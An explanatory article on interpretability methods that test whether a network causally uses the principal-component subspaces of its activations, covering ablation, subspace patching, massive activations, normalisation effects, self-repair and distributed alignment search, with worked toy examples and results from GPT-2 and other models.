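# Causal tests of whether a network uses the principal subspaces of its activations

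## What does it mean for a network to use a direction in its activations?

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, its activation, which later layers use to compute the output. An activation may have hundreds or thousands of entries, but across many inputs, activations often vary mostly along a few directions. Researchers find these directions with principal component analysis, a statistical method more than a century old. They have applied it to networks since at least 1991, when Jeffrey Elman used it to trace how the internal state of a small recurrent network changed from word to word, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

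A plot of activations along their main directions can show separate clusters for inputs with different meanings, or points that trace out a recognisable shape. The plot does not show whether this pattern affects the rest of the network's computation. To test that, researchers change the activation along chosen directions, let the network finish its computation, and compare the result with the undisturbed output.

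### Activations in a transformer

Most of these experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Each component of the network computes something from the current stream and adds its result back in. After any given layer, then, the stream equals the token's initial vector plus the sum of everything the components have added so far. In the jargon of the field, a component "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector and "reads" from it when it multiplies the stream by one of its weight matrices. (A normalisation step also rescales the stream before each reading; it matters little here.)

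The two kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query vector for the current token, and a key and a value vector for that token and each one before it. How well the query matches each key determines how much weight each token gets. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream. An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It expands the stream into a longer hidden vector, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by an output matrix that brings it back to the size of the stream.

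GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Its residual stream has 768 numbers per token, and each MLP layer's hidden vector has 3,072. "Activation" can refer to either of these or to the output of a single head, so a claim about a direction in the activations needs to specify which one it means.

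### Projection and principal components

A direction in activation space is a vector v of length one. The projection of an activation a onto v is the number v·a, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, which measures how far a extends along v. Subtracting (v·a)v from a leaves a vector perpendicular to v. For a subspace with more dimensions, the part of a inside it is the sum of (v·a)v over a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors v that span the subspace. Every activation splits in exactly one way into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it, so an experimenter can change the first part without changing the second.

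Principal component analysis picks out directions by how much the data vary along them. It makes new, uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). One collects activations on many inputs, subtracts their mean, and computes the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of entries varies together. The eigenvectors of that matrix are the principal components, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along its component. The share of variance explained by the first k components is the sum of their eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

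This calculation uses only the activations, not the weights of the later layers or the network's output.

### Varying, decodable and used

People usually say that a network uses a direction v when later computation depends on it, so that changing v·a while holding everything else fixed changes the output on at least some inputs. Two other claims are easily confused with this one. The weakest of the three is that activations vary along the direction, meaning that v·a differs from input to input. A stronger claim is that some variable, such as whether a sentence is true or how deeply a bracket is nested, is decodable from the direction. This means that a probe, which is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations, can predict the variable from v·a.

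Information can be decoded from a direction only if the activations vary along it, because a coordinate that is the same for every input can't be used to distinguish inputs. But neither variation nor decodability implies that the network depends on the direction. A network small enough to work out by hand shows why.

Suppose a hidden layer has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which are uncorrelated across inputs. The variance of x₁ is 100, the variance of x₂ is 1, and the output is y = 3x₂. The principal components are the two axes, and the first, x₁, explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99%. But setting x₁ to zero on every input, or adding 50 to it, has no effect on y. Adding 1 to x₂ raises y by 3.

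Suppose also that x₁ is positive whenever the input is in English and negative whenever it is in French. A probe on x₁ would identify the language every time, and a plot of the first component would show two clean clusters, but the output would still not depend on x₁.

The general linear case is hardly more complicated. Let the output be y = w·a + b, where w is the vector of readout weights and b a constant. Write wᵢ for the part of w that lies along the i-th principal component and λᵢ for the variance along that component. The components are uncorrelated, so the cross terms vanish and

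Var(y) = w₁²λ₁ + w₂²λ₂ + … = Σ wᵢ²λᵢ

In the example, this gives 0² × 100 + 3² × 1 = 9, all of it from the second component. Each component contributes its variance multiplied by its squared readout weight. Principal component analysis measures the variance but does not take the readout weight into account. A component with 1% of the variance contributes as much as one with 99% if its readout weight is about ten times as large.

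Variance is still a useful guide when nothing else is known. If the readout weights are unrelated to the principal components, the squared weights are equal on average, so components with more variance contribute more to the output on average. It is then reasonable to look at the top components first, but this relies on an assumption about the weights that cannot be checked from the activations alone. The ranking of components can also change while the function stays the same. If we multiply x₂ by 20 in the example and divide its readout weight by 20, the output is unchanged, but x₂ now has variance 400 and becomes the first component.

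Statisticians met the same problem in regression, where they often predict an outcome from the first few principal components of the data. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) gave four examples in which components with small variance matter as much as those with large variance, to counter what he saw as a growing misconception that the small ones are rarely useful.

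The variance formula is exact only when the readout is linear. In a deep network, the effect of a small change along a component varies between inputs, and the effect of a large change may not be predictable from the effects of small ones. This is a good reason to intervene on the running network instead of reasoning from its activation statistics.

### Nullspace and rowspace

The first coordinate in the example has no effect because the readout multiplies it by zero. Matrices in real networks do the same to whole subspaces. The nullspace of a matrix W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. The rowspace of W is the set of all combinations of its rows, and it contains exactly the vectors perpendicular to the nullspace. Any vector v is the sum of a nullspace part and a rowspace part, and only the rowspace part affects Wv. In the two-coordinate network, the nullspace is the x₁ axis and the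 rowspace is the x₂ axis.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, calculate the size of the nullspace for the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small. The output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it must map at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions of the hidden vector to zero, which is three quarters of the space. The hidden vector affects the rest of the network only through this matrix, so no change within the nullspace, however large, affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call such directions causally disconnected.

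Nothing in the architecture stops the hidden vector produced by the non-linear function from varying within the nullspace. A principal component of that vector may therefore lie partly, or in principle wholly, in the nullspace. A probe can decode a variable from the part in the nullspace just as well as from any other part.

The residual stream is different because many components read it. A single attention head in GPT-2 Small forms its queries, keys and values with matrices that each have 64 rows (768 divided among 12 heads), so each matrix's output is unaffected by at least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions. But these dimensions can differ from head to head. The heads of one layer have 12 × 3 × 64 = 2,304 such rows in total, three times the number of dimensions in the stream, so there need not be any direction that all of them leave unread. Showing that a direction in the residual stream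 is disconnected would require checking every later component that reads the stream, including the final matrix that turns it into predictions.

### Ablation and patching

The simpler of the two basic tests for dependence is ablation, which removes the information in a component or subspace by replacing its activation with zero, its average, or its value on a random input. These replacements also have side effects. If performance falls, something in the subspace mattered, while unchanged performance suggests that the network didn't need the information.

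Subspace patching makes a sharper prediction. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records the activation, then runs it on a base input and replaces the activation's coordinates in one subspace with those from the source. Everything perpendicular to the subspace keeps its base value. For a single direction v, with base activation a and source activation s, the rule is

patched activation = a + (v·s − v·a)v

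The intervention moves the base activation along v by the difference between the source and base projections onto v. If v carries a variable that the output depends on, the network should behave as though that variable had its source value.

In the two-coordinate network, a base activation of (8, 1) gives an output of 3, and a source activation of (−12, −2) gives −6. Patching from source to base along the first axis, which has 99% of the variance, produces (−12, 1) and leaves the output at 3. Patching along the second axis, which has 1% of the variance, produces (8, −2) and changes the output to −6, the source's value.

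The formula also shows two reasons why a patch might have no effect. The two projections may be nearly equal, so that the patch changes little, or they may differ but the later layers do not use the direction. Only the second is evidence about the network, so it helps to compare the projections before drawing conclusions from a null result. The same rule applies when a researcher learns the subspace by optimising the patch's effect instead of taking it from principal component analysis.

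### Decodable variables in trained networks

A hand-built example shows that a probe can decode information from an activation even when the network doesn't depend on it, but only tests on trained networks can show that this happens in practice. One explanation from Barez and colleagues is that an activation can retain information from earlier processing that a probe detects but no later layer uses.

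Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared what probes can decode from a network with what the network uses, in a setting where they knew the relevant variables in advance. They trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on strings of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, the network must find the most recent bracket still open. Probes could decode both the nesting depth and the distance between brackets from the residual stream, but ablating the subspace for depth, or a low-dimensional subspace for distance, changed accuracy very little. On the harder versions of the task, blocking the second layer's attention from the closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about 1 point.

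Sharma and colleagues intervened on the attention head's queries and keys and found that the same directions help determine where the head attends, so the null result from ablation doesn't show that the network ignores depth and distance. In general, ablating a direction the network uses can leave performance unchanged, because the network may have a second copy of the information or another route to the output.

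A weak probe result is also poor evidence that a network doesn't use an activation. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that they had trained to count objects in simple images. In the final layers, a probe decoded the total count with over 90% accuracy from the activations of image patches containing objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but replacing activations did change the answer. For example, moving the activation of one square from an image with two objects into an image with only that square changed the answer from one to two. These experiments replaced whole activations rather than subspaces, so they don't test whether the network uses particular directions.

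In large language models, the difference between what can be decoded and what controls the output tends to be one of degree. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that a linear method can recover a word's category in all four models it compares, but that the directions it finds control the models' word predictions to very different extents. In Qwen3 14B, the control is often weak even where decoding works reasonably well. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a probe that tells true statements from false ones and breaks it down into features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that writes each activation as a combination of a few learned directions. Removing the features that best match the probe's weights seldom changed the model's behaviour. When the selection also took into account how active the features were, removing them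 changed the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often. A probe can therefore still help researchers decide which features to test, even when its weights alone pick out the wrong ones.

### The indirect object identification task

Much of the argument about subspace patching turns on one small language task. Consider these two openings:

- When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to
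- When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to

Both sentences should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which occurs twice. They differ only in whether "John" comes first or second in the opening clause.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 Small does this. They measured its performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the same task under the stricter standard of requiring the exact next word.

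The proposed circuit, the set of components that together perform the task, has 26 attention heads and works in three main steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and write a signal about where it occurred. Four S-Inhibition heads ("S" for subject) in layers 7 and 8, counting from zero, then carry that signal to the last token. There, the Name Mover heads (the main ones are in layers 9 and 10) read the signal into their queries. This lowers their attention to the repeated name, so they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

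The S-Inhibition heads could write the identity of the name to avoid, its position, or both. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on altered sentences. When the replacement carried the right name but the wrong position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, and the model on average preferred the wrong name. When the position was right and the name random, the difference only fell to 2.45. The results for all six combinations they tried fit fairly well to a sum of two terms, about 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name. Each term is positive when its signal is right and negative when it is inverted. Position is the stronger signal, and it seems to be relative, since lengthening the start of the sentence while keeping the distance between the two Johns constant made no difference.

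The circuit is an incomplete account of the model. The model keeps 87% of its logit difference when every attention head outside the circuit is knocked out. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out the three main Name Mover heads, the difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers largely unexplored. The model could not do the task with all the MLP layers after the first knocked out, although knocking out any one of them did little harm.

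The position signal is still a good target for subspace patching. It has two values, first or second, and Makelov and colleagues reasoned that a single direction could plausibly carry it. In the sentence pair above, the signal at the last token steers attention away from the second name in the first sentence and away from the first name in the other. Suppose we run the model on the first sentence and patch in the value along that direction from the other. If the direction carries the signal, the Name Mover heads should now attend to "John" instead of "Mary", and the model should give the wrong answer.

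## What does removing the top principal components show?

The most direct way to test whether a network uses the top k principal components of its activations is to remove them and measure how much worse the network performs. This tests whether the network needs those components. The opposite test, which keeps only the top k and removes the rest, tests whether they are enough on their own.

The tests for necessity and sufficiency can disagree. If a network's output is the product x₁x₂, deleting either coordinate makes the output zero, so both are necessary and neither is sufficient. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and positive, and the output is the larger of the two, either coordinate is sufficient and neither is necessary. In the earlier two-coordinate network, where y = 3x₂, the first component fails both tests because deleting it leaves y unchanged and keeping only that component makes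 y constant.

### Ways to delete a component

Let P be the matrix that projects an activation onto the top k components, so that Pa is the part of a inside their subspace. Let μ be the average activation and s the activation on a randomly chosen input. The three usual deletions are:

- zero ablation: a − Pa
- mean ablation: a − P(a − μ)
- resample ablation: a − P(a − s)

Resample ablation is subspace patching with a random source. The keep-only test usually replaces the activation's component outside the subspace with its mean, which gives μ + P(a − μ).

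These choices matter because they can set an activation to very different values. Suppose the activation along some direction is 4 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false. The uninformative value is the midpoint, 3. Mean ablation sets the activation to 3 if the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but zero ablation sets it to 0, which is further towards "false" than any false statement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such interventions on one scale, where +1 is the original value, 0 the midpoint and −1 the value for the opposite class. On this scale, zero ablation of the true statement is a dose of −3. Resample ablation gives 2 or 4 depending on the draw, so it takes many draws to get a stable average.

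### Choosing a control

Deleting almost anything from a network does some damage, so experiments commonly compare the result with deleting a random subspace of the same number of dimensions. This is a weak control for principal components, because a random direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream has on average only 1/768 (0.13%) of the total variance, and deleting it barely changes the activations. Random directions can also have much less variance than directions that weren't chosen for their variance. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that directions fitted to labelled texts held 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance, while random directions averaged 0.05% to 0.26%.

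A better control is to remove something equally active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on 26 learned features that seemed to be involved when Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself under steering. Deleting them lowered the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while deleting random features that were active as often and as strongly raised it slightly, to 4.2%.

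No control deletion can exactly match the removal of the top principal components, because no other subspace of the same dimension has as much variance. An experimenter can instead delete a larger number of lower components with the same total variance, but this is impossible if the first component holds more than half of the variance. The alternative is to move the activations in a random direction by the same distance that removing the top components moves them.

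It also helps to check which predictions get worse. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model tracks the length of a line of text. The researchers averaged the activations for each character count, then set the top principal components of those averages to zero in one early layer. The loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break, which is where the count should matter. A general disturbance would have hurt other predictions too. Averaging first removes most of the variation unrelated to the count, so these components differ from those that PCA on all the activations would give.

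Removing the top principal components can also serve as a control when testing another subspace. *H-Probes* (2026) deletes a subspace that encodes positions in a tree and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of top components and that of deleting a random subspace.

### Keeping only the top components of GPT-2

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) ran the keep-only test on GPT-2, projecting the residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 onto its top components. Salfati measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. The intact model had a perplexity of 47 on the test texts, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

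Keeping only 8 of the 768 dimensions, which held about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity to 3,441. Keeping 64 dimensions, with 99% of the variance, raised it to 524. Keeping 256, a third of the total, preserved about 99.9% of the variance but still raised perplexity to 145, three times the normal value.

Salfati works at fraQtl, which develops compression methods, and tested the model on only 16 held-out samples. Errors may also have accumulated across blocks. The differences are so large that these limitations probably don't change the main result that the top components are not enough. The model needs something in the remaining 0.1% of the variance. This is consistent with the formula for the variance of a linear readout, where a component with little variance can still matter if its weight is large.

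The keep-only test shows that the model needs the discarded directions, but not whether it also needs the high-variance directions that were kept. Finding that out requires a test that deletes them. The keep-only test therefore can't establish Salfati's further conclusion that the high-variance directions are not the computationally important ones.

### Massive activations

A few extreme values can account for most of the variance in a set of activations. Suppose activations have variance 1 along each of 768 directions, but one token in every hundred has an extra 1,000 along one of those directions. These tokens add 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900 to the variance along that direction, while the other 767 directions have a total variance of 767. The first principal component therefore accounts for 93% of the variance, even though 99 in 100 tokens don't have the extreme value.

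Language models produce values like this, known as massive activations. Early MLP layers write them into a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens, often the first token. Later attention heads put much of their attention on those tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere harmless.

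*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the effect on principal component analysis. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the first component holds 5% of the variance in the initial token vectors, 59% after layer 2 and about 93% after layers 3 to 5. In randomly initialised copies of the model, it holds about 4% to 5% at the same layers. Training therefore produces the dominant component, but this doesn't show that it represents anything about the text.

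In some models, the first component's large share of the variance comes almost entirely from the first token of each text. In the middle layer of GPT-2, the first component holds 97% of the variance over all tokens, but only 4% when the first tokens are left out. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share drops from 97% to 3%. Other models also have massive activations at other tokens. Without the first tokens, the first component still holds 88% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

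This makes Salfati's percentages much less surprising. Most of the variance in GPT-2's middle layers is the difference between the first token and the other tokens, so a projection can preserve 95% of the variance and still discard most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

Delisle and Tan also trained probes to classify texts by topic, sentiment and emotion. The probes averaged 80.0% accuracy over four tasks on GPT-2's full activations, and they did equally well without the first principal component. They reached only 38% on that component alone, little better than guessing.

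### Deleting the first component

Delisle and Tan tested whether models need the first component, even though it reveals little about the text. At the middle layer of eight models, they set the first component to its mean. For comparison, they separately did the same to the second component and to a random direction, and in another run they replaced the first component with its average at the same position in the text. For five of the models, the table gives the loss without any edit and the increase from each edit, in nats per token.

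| Model | Unedited loss | First component deleted | First component set to its average for that position | Second component deleted | Random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | +0.80 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.01 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.98 | +0.22 | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | +2.01 | 0.00 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.58 | +5.87 | +1.86 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.00 | +0.18 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

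Deleting the first principal component hurts every model. GPT-2's perplexity more than doubles, and Qwen's rises about 350-fold. The models depend on this component, so Salfati's broader conclusion is wrong for it.

But the replacement by position barely harms GPT-2 and Llama. It removes all differences between texts and keeps only the contrast between the first token's huge value and the smaller values of later tokens. Both models depend on the component having its usual value at each position, but hardly use it to carry information about the text's content. Subspace patching would give a different impression from deletion here. Delisle and Tan note that on the indirect object task, the base and source sentences can have identical values along the first component, in which case patching it changes nothing. In Qwen, the replacement by position still adds 1.9 nats, which is consistent with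 its massive activations not being confined to the first token.

The effect also depends on the layer where this direction is removed. In Llama, removing it from the layer 1 MLP's output raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91. Restoring its original value at the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.82, because the layers in between had already computed their results without it. Someone who removed the direction only at the middle layer would underestimate how much the model relies on it.

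### Deleting the leading part and the rest

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, deleted the leading principal components and, separately, all the others. They gave language models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and added a vector for a concept to the activation at one of them. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". A set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers largely controls whether the model names a position at all.

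Adding the concept vector changes the value vectors that these heads combine. For each head and each trial, Zou and colleagues wrote this change as a matrix and used singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simple parts, called modes, ordered by size. They then subtracted some of the modes' contributions from the outputs of all 32 heads at once and let the rest of the model run. The table shows how often the models named the correct position for concepts they were relatively good at locating.

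| Model | Nothing removed | Five leading modes removed | All other modes removed | All modes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 5.1% | 44.6% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.7% | 13.5% | 81.2% | 13.9% |

In all three models, removing the five leading modes does nearly as much damage as removing all of them, and removing the others does little. The effect is much weaker in Llama, where most of the ability survives even without any of the modes and so must depend on something else. But Llama provides the fairest comparison because the two deletions are similar in size, with the five leading modes accounting for 53% of the squared size of the heads' response and the others for 47%. Removing the leading five lowers performance by 12 percentage points, compared with 2 for removing the others.

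Removing the leading modes in Qwen reduced the share of trials in which the model named any position from 50% to 7%. It mostly answered "none" instead of naming the wrong position, which fits the role that Zou and colleagues assign to these heads.

These modes come from the difference between a run with the added vector and one without it, so they are not principal components of the activations. The decomposition is different for every head and trial, so there is no single fixed subspace. An advantage of taking differences is that it cancels the constant features of the activations that dominate the first principal component. The result supports the idea that a few leading directions can account for most of an effect, but it doesn't show that the top principal components of a layer generally do.

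### The side effect of normalisation

A deletion can change the output even when no later weight touches the deleted direction. The reason is the normalisation step before each reading of the residual stream. In one common version, root-mean-square normalisation, the network divides every entry of the activation h by

σ = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

where d is the number of entries, and then multiplies each one by a learned constant.

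If the two-coordinate network includes this step, without the learned constants, and h = (10, 1), then σ = √(101/2) ≈ 7.11. The second coordinate becomes 0.14, and the output, which is three times that, is 0.42. Deleting the first coordinate gives h = (0, 1) and σ = √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, so the second coordinate becomes 1.41 and the output is 4.24. The output is about ten times as large, even though the deleted coordinate has a readout weight of zero.

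Earlier, the sign of x₁ distinguished English inputs from French ones. Replacing 10 with −10 would turn an English value into a French one, but the output would stay at 0.42 because σ depends only on the square. The network therefore depends on the size of the first coordinate, not on the language its sign encodes. Resample ablation disrupts the network less than zero ablation in this example because it usually substitutes a value of typical size.

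Deleting the top principal component is especially likely to change the scale of what remains. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between an activation's value along this component and the length of the activation vector. Deleting the component from a token with a massive activation removes most of that length, and normalisation then enlarges what is left. This may cause some of the damage in their deletion test, but the test doesn't show how much.

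Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the effect for the last normalisation before the output. Let L be the model's original logit for the right token and D the change in the ablated component's own contribution to it. If the scale factor is S before the ablation and S′ after it, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1)L + (S/S′)D

Suppose the original logit is 15 and the deleted component contributed 0.5, so D = −0.5. If the scale factor shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss. For one attention head in Pythia-160M, at the tokens where it contributed most, S/S′ was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

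Normalisation can make an unused direction look important or a useful one look unimportant. Experimenters can detect both errors by repeating the test with the normalisation scale factors fixed at their values from the run with no components removed.

### Self-repair

A deletion that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because a copy of the information may remain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed language-separating subspaces from models' activations. Probes trained before the removal got much worse at telling the languages apart, but new probes trained on the edited activations could still do it.

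Later layers can also make up for the deletion. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, though one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of that layer's output. When they ablated an attention layer, a slightly later one often contributed more than before, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less.

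Rushing and Nanda measured this self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the right token and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late-layer heads across several families of models. It was usually partial and varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. They estimated that normalisation might explain 30% of it.

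The clearest false negative comes from the backup heads in the indirect object task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted the three main Name Mover heads of GPT-2 Small, and the logit difference of 2.57 changed by only 0.28. Deleting the main heads and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so testing one group at a time would badly underestimate the importance of both.

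Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that some later components always counteract the main signal in proportion to its strength, and that this stops when the signal is deleted. Suppose one component adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a later one subtracts 3 in response. Deleting the first component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10, even though no component has switched on.

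To test whether backups switch on when the signal is lost, they varied the strength of a few key neurons in four models that judged statements true or false. If backups do switch on, their contribution should stay flat and then jump, but it changed roughly linearly. Of the 81 downstream directions tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. This may be because removing a head shrinks the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for its opposite doesn't necessarily do so.

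Both mechanisms may operate in the same network. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten heads of Pythia-410M one after another, backup heads responded more strongly, and the heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it.

A small effect means different things under the two accounts. If a later component was already opposing the signal before the deletion, the fall of 7 in the example is the correct net effect, and it is misleading only as a measure of the first component's direct contribution. If a backup takes over after the deletion, the small effect hides a function that the deleted component performed in the intact network.

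Later layers could compensate for a missing subspace in the same way, although these experiments deleted heads, layers and neurons rather than principal components. Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring how much the effect of deleting each candidate head grows once the main heads are gone. This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best measure that used only the intact model. The same method would work for principal components, by deleting the top ones and then checking whether deleting any of the others does more damage than it did in the intact model.

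## How does distributed alignment search find a subspace?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for directions by the effect of patching them, whereas deletion tests start from directions that a researcher has already chosen, usually for their variance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher must first propose the algorithm, and DAS then searches for a subspace that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables.

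### Causal abstraction

A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing its counterpart in the network always have matching effects. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third.

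To test this, suppose the base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. In the algorithm, the stored sum is 4 for the base and 9 for the source. Using the source's 9 in the base calculation gives 9 + 5 = 14, which neither input gives by itself. If some part of the network holds the stored sum, copying its value from the source run to the base run should make the network output 14.

The swap can distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers on every ordinary input. If the algorithm instead added the last two numbers first, its ordinary answers would not change, but its stored sum for the source would be 11, so the same swap would give 1 + 11 = 12.

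This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general theory, in which exact abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree everywhere, and an imperfect match counts as an approximate abstraction.

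### Why single neurons are not enough

A variable's counterpart in a network may not be a neuron or a group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. The hidden layer rotates the input by 20°, and the network outputs "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8.

The hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) when p is false and q is true, and (0.60, 1.28) when both are true. Suppose the first hidden neuron stands for p. Copying its value from the second input to the first gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The algorithm predicts "true", because both p and q should now be true.

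Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network answers "true". The network represents p separately from q, along a direction that mixes both neurons. In a larger network nobody knows this direction in advance, so DAS learns it.

### The search step by step

1. Choose an algorithm that solves the task and one of its intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer of the network, a token if it is a language model, and a number of dimensions k for the subspace.
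3. Collect pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the algorithm on the base input with the variable set to its source value, and record the output as the label.
4. Start from a random orthogonal change of basis, which is a rotation of the activation space, possibly with a reflection. Express both activations in the new basis, replace the base's first k coordinates with the source's, change back, and let the network finish its computation.
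5. Adjust the change of basis by gradient descent to make the labels more likely, while keeping the network's own weights frozen.
6. Measure IIA on pairs that the search has not seen.

If an algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates, and different blocks can take their values from different source inputs.

Let V be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. If the base activation is a and the source activation is s, the patched activation is

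a + VVᵀ(s − a)

which is the earlier patching rule extended to k directions. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the algorithm's label y*, added up over the pairs:

L(V) = −Σ log p(y* | base input, with a replaced by a + VVᵀ(s − a))

The search changes only V. The original method learned a full change of basis, but the patch depends only on the subspace that the k chosen directions span. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, therefore learns just those k vectors. For one direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, that is 768 numbers instead of 768² = 589,824.

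### How the loss differs from variance

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out that principal component analysis (PCA), like DAS, gives linear features, meaning projections of an activation onto a line. But PCA chooses V to maximise the variance inside the subspace, tr(VᵀCV), where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. DAS chooses V to minimise a loss that depends on the later layers and on a hypothesis about what they compute.

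The earlier two-coordinate network shows how far apart the two objectives can be. Its output is y = 3x₂, and x₁ has variance 100 while x₂ has variance 1. Suppose the hypothesised variable is the output itself, so that a successful patch gives the source's value of y. Since y is a number, squared error can stand in for cross-entropy. If v makes an angle θ with the x₁ axis, and base and source are independent draws, the average squared error after patching is

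9 cos²θ (2 cos²θ + 200 sin²θ)

The error is 18 at 0°, where v is the x₁ axis (the first principal component) and the patch does nothing. It rises to about 455 near 45°, then falls to 0 at 90°, where v is the x₂ axis. The best direction is therefore the one with 1% of the variance. A search that starts closer to the x₁ axis will move to that axis and stop there, even though patching along it has no effect.

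Geiger, Wu and colleagues warn that the starting point matters in practice, and they report the best of three random starts. One failed search is therefore weak evidence that a subspace doesn't exist. A successful search doesn't establish that the network normally uses the subspace, because the loss favors any direction with the right effect on the output, including a direction in an MLP layer along which activations hardly vary on normal inputs.

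### The hierarchical equality task

The first main test in the original paper was a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects a, b, c and d, and the answer is true if (a = b) = (c = d), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm computes one true-or-false variable for each pair and then compares the two.

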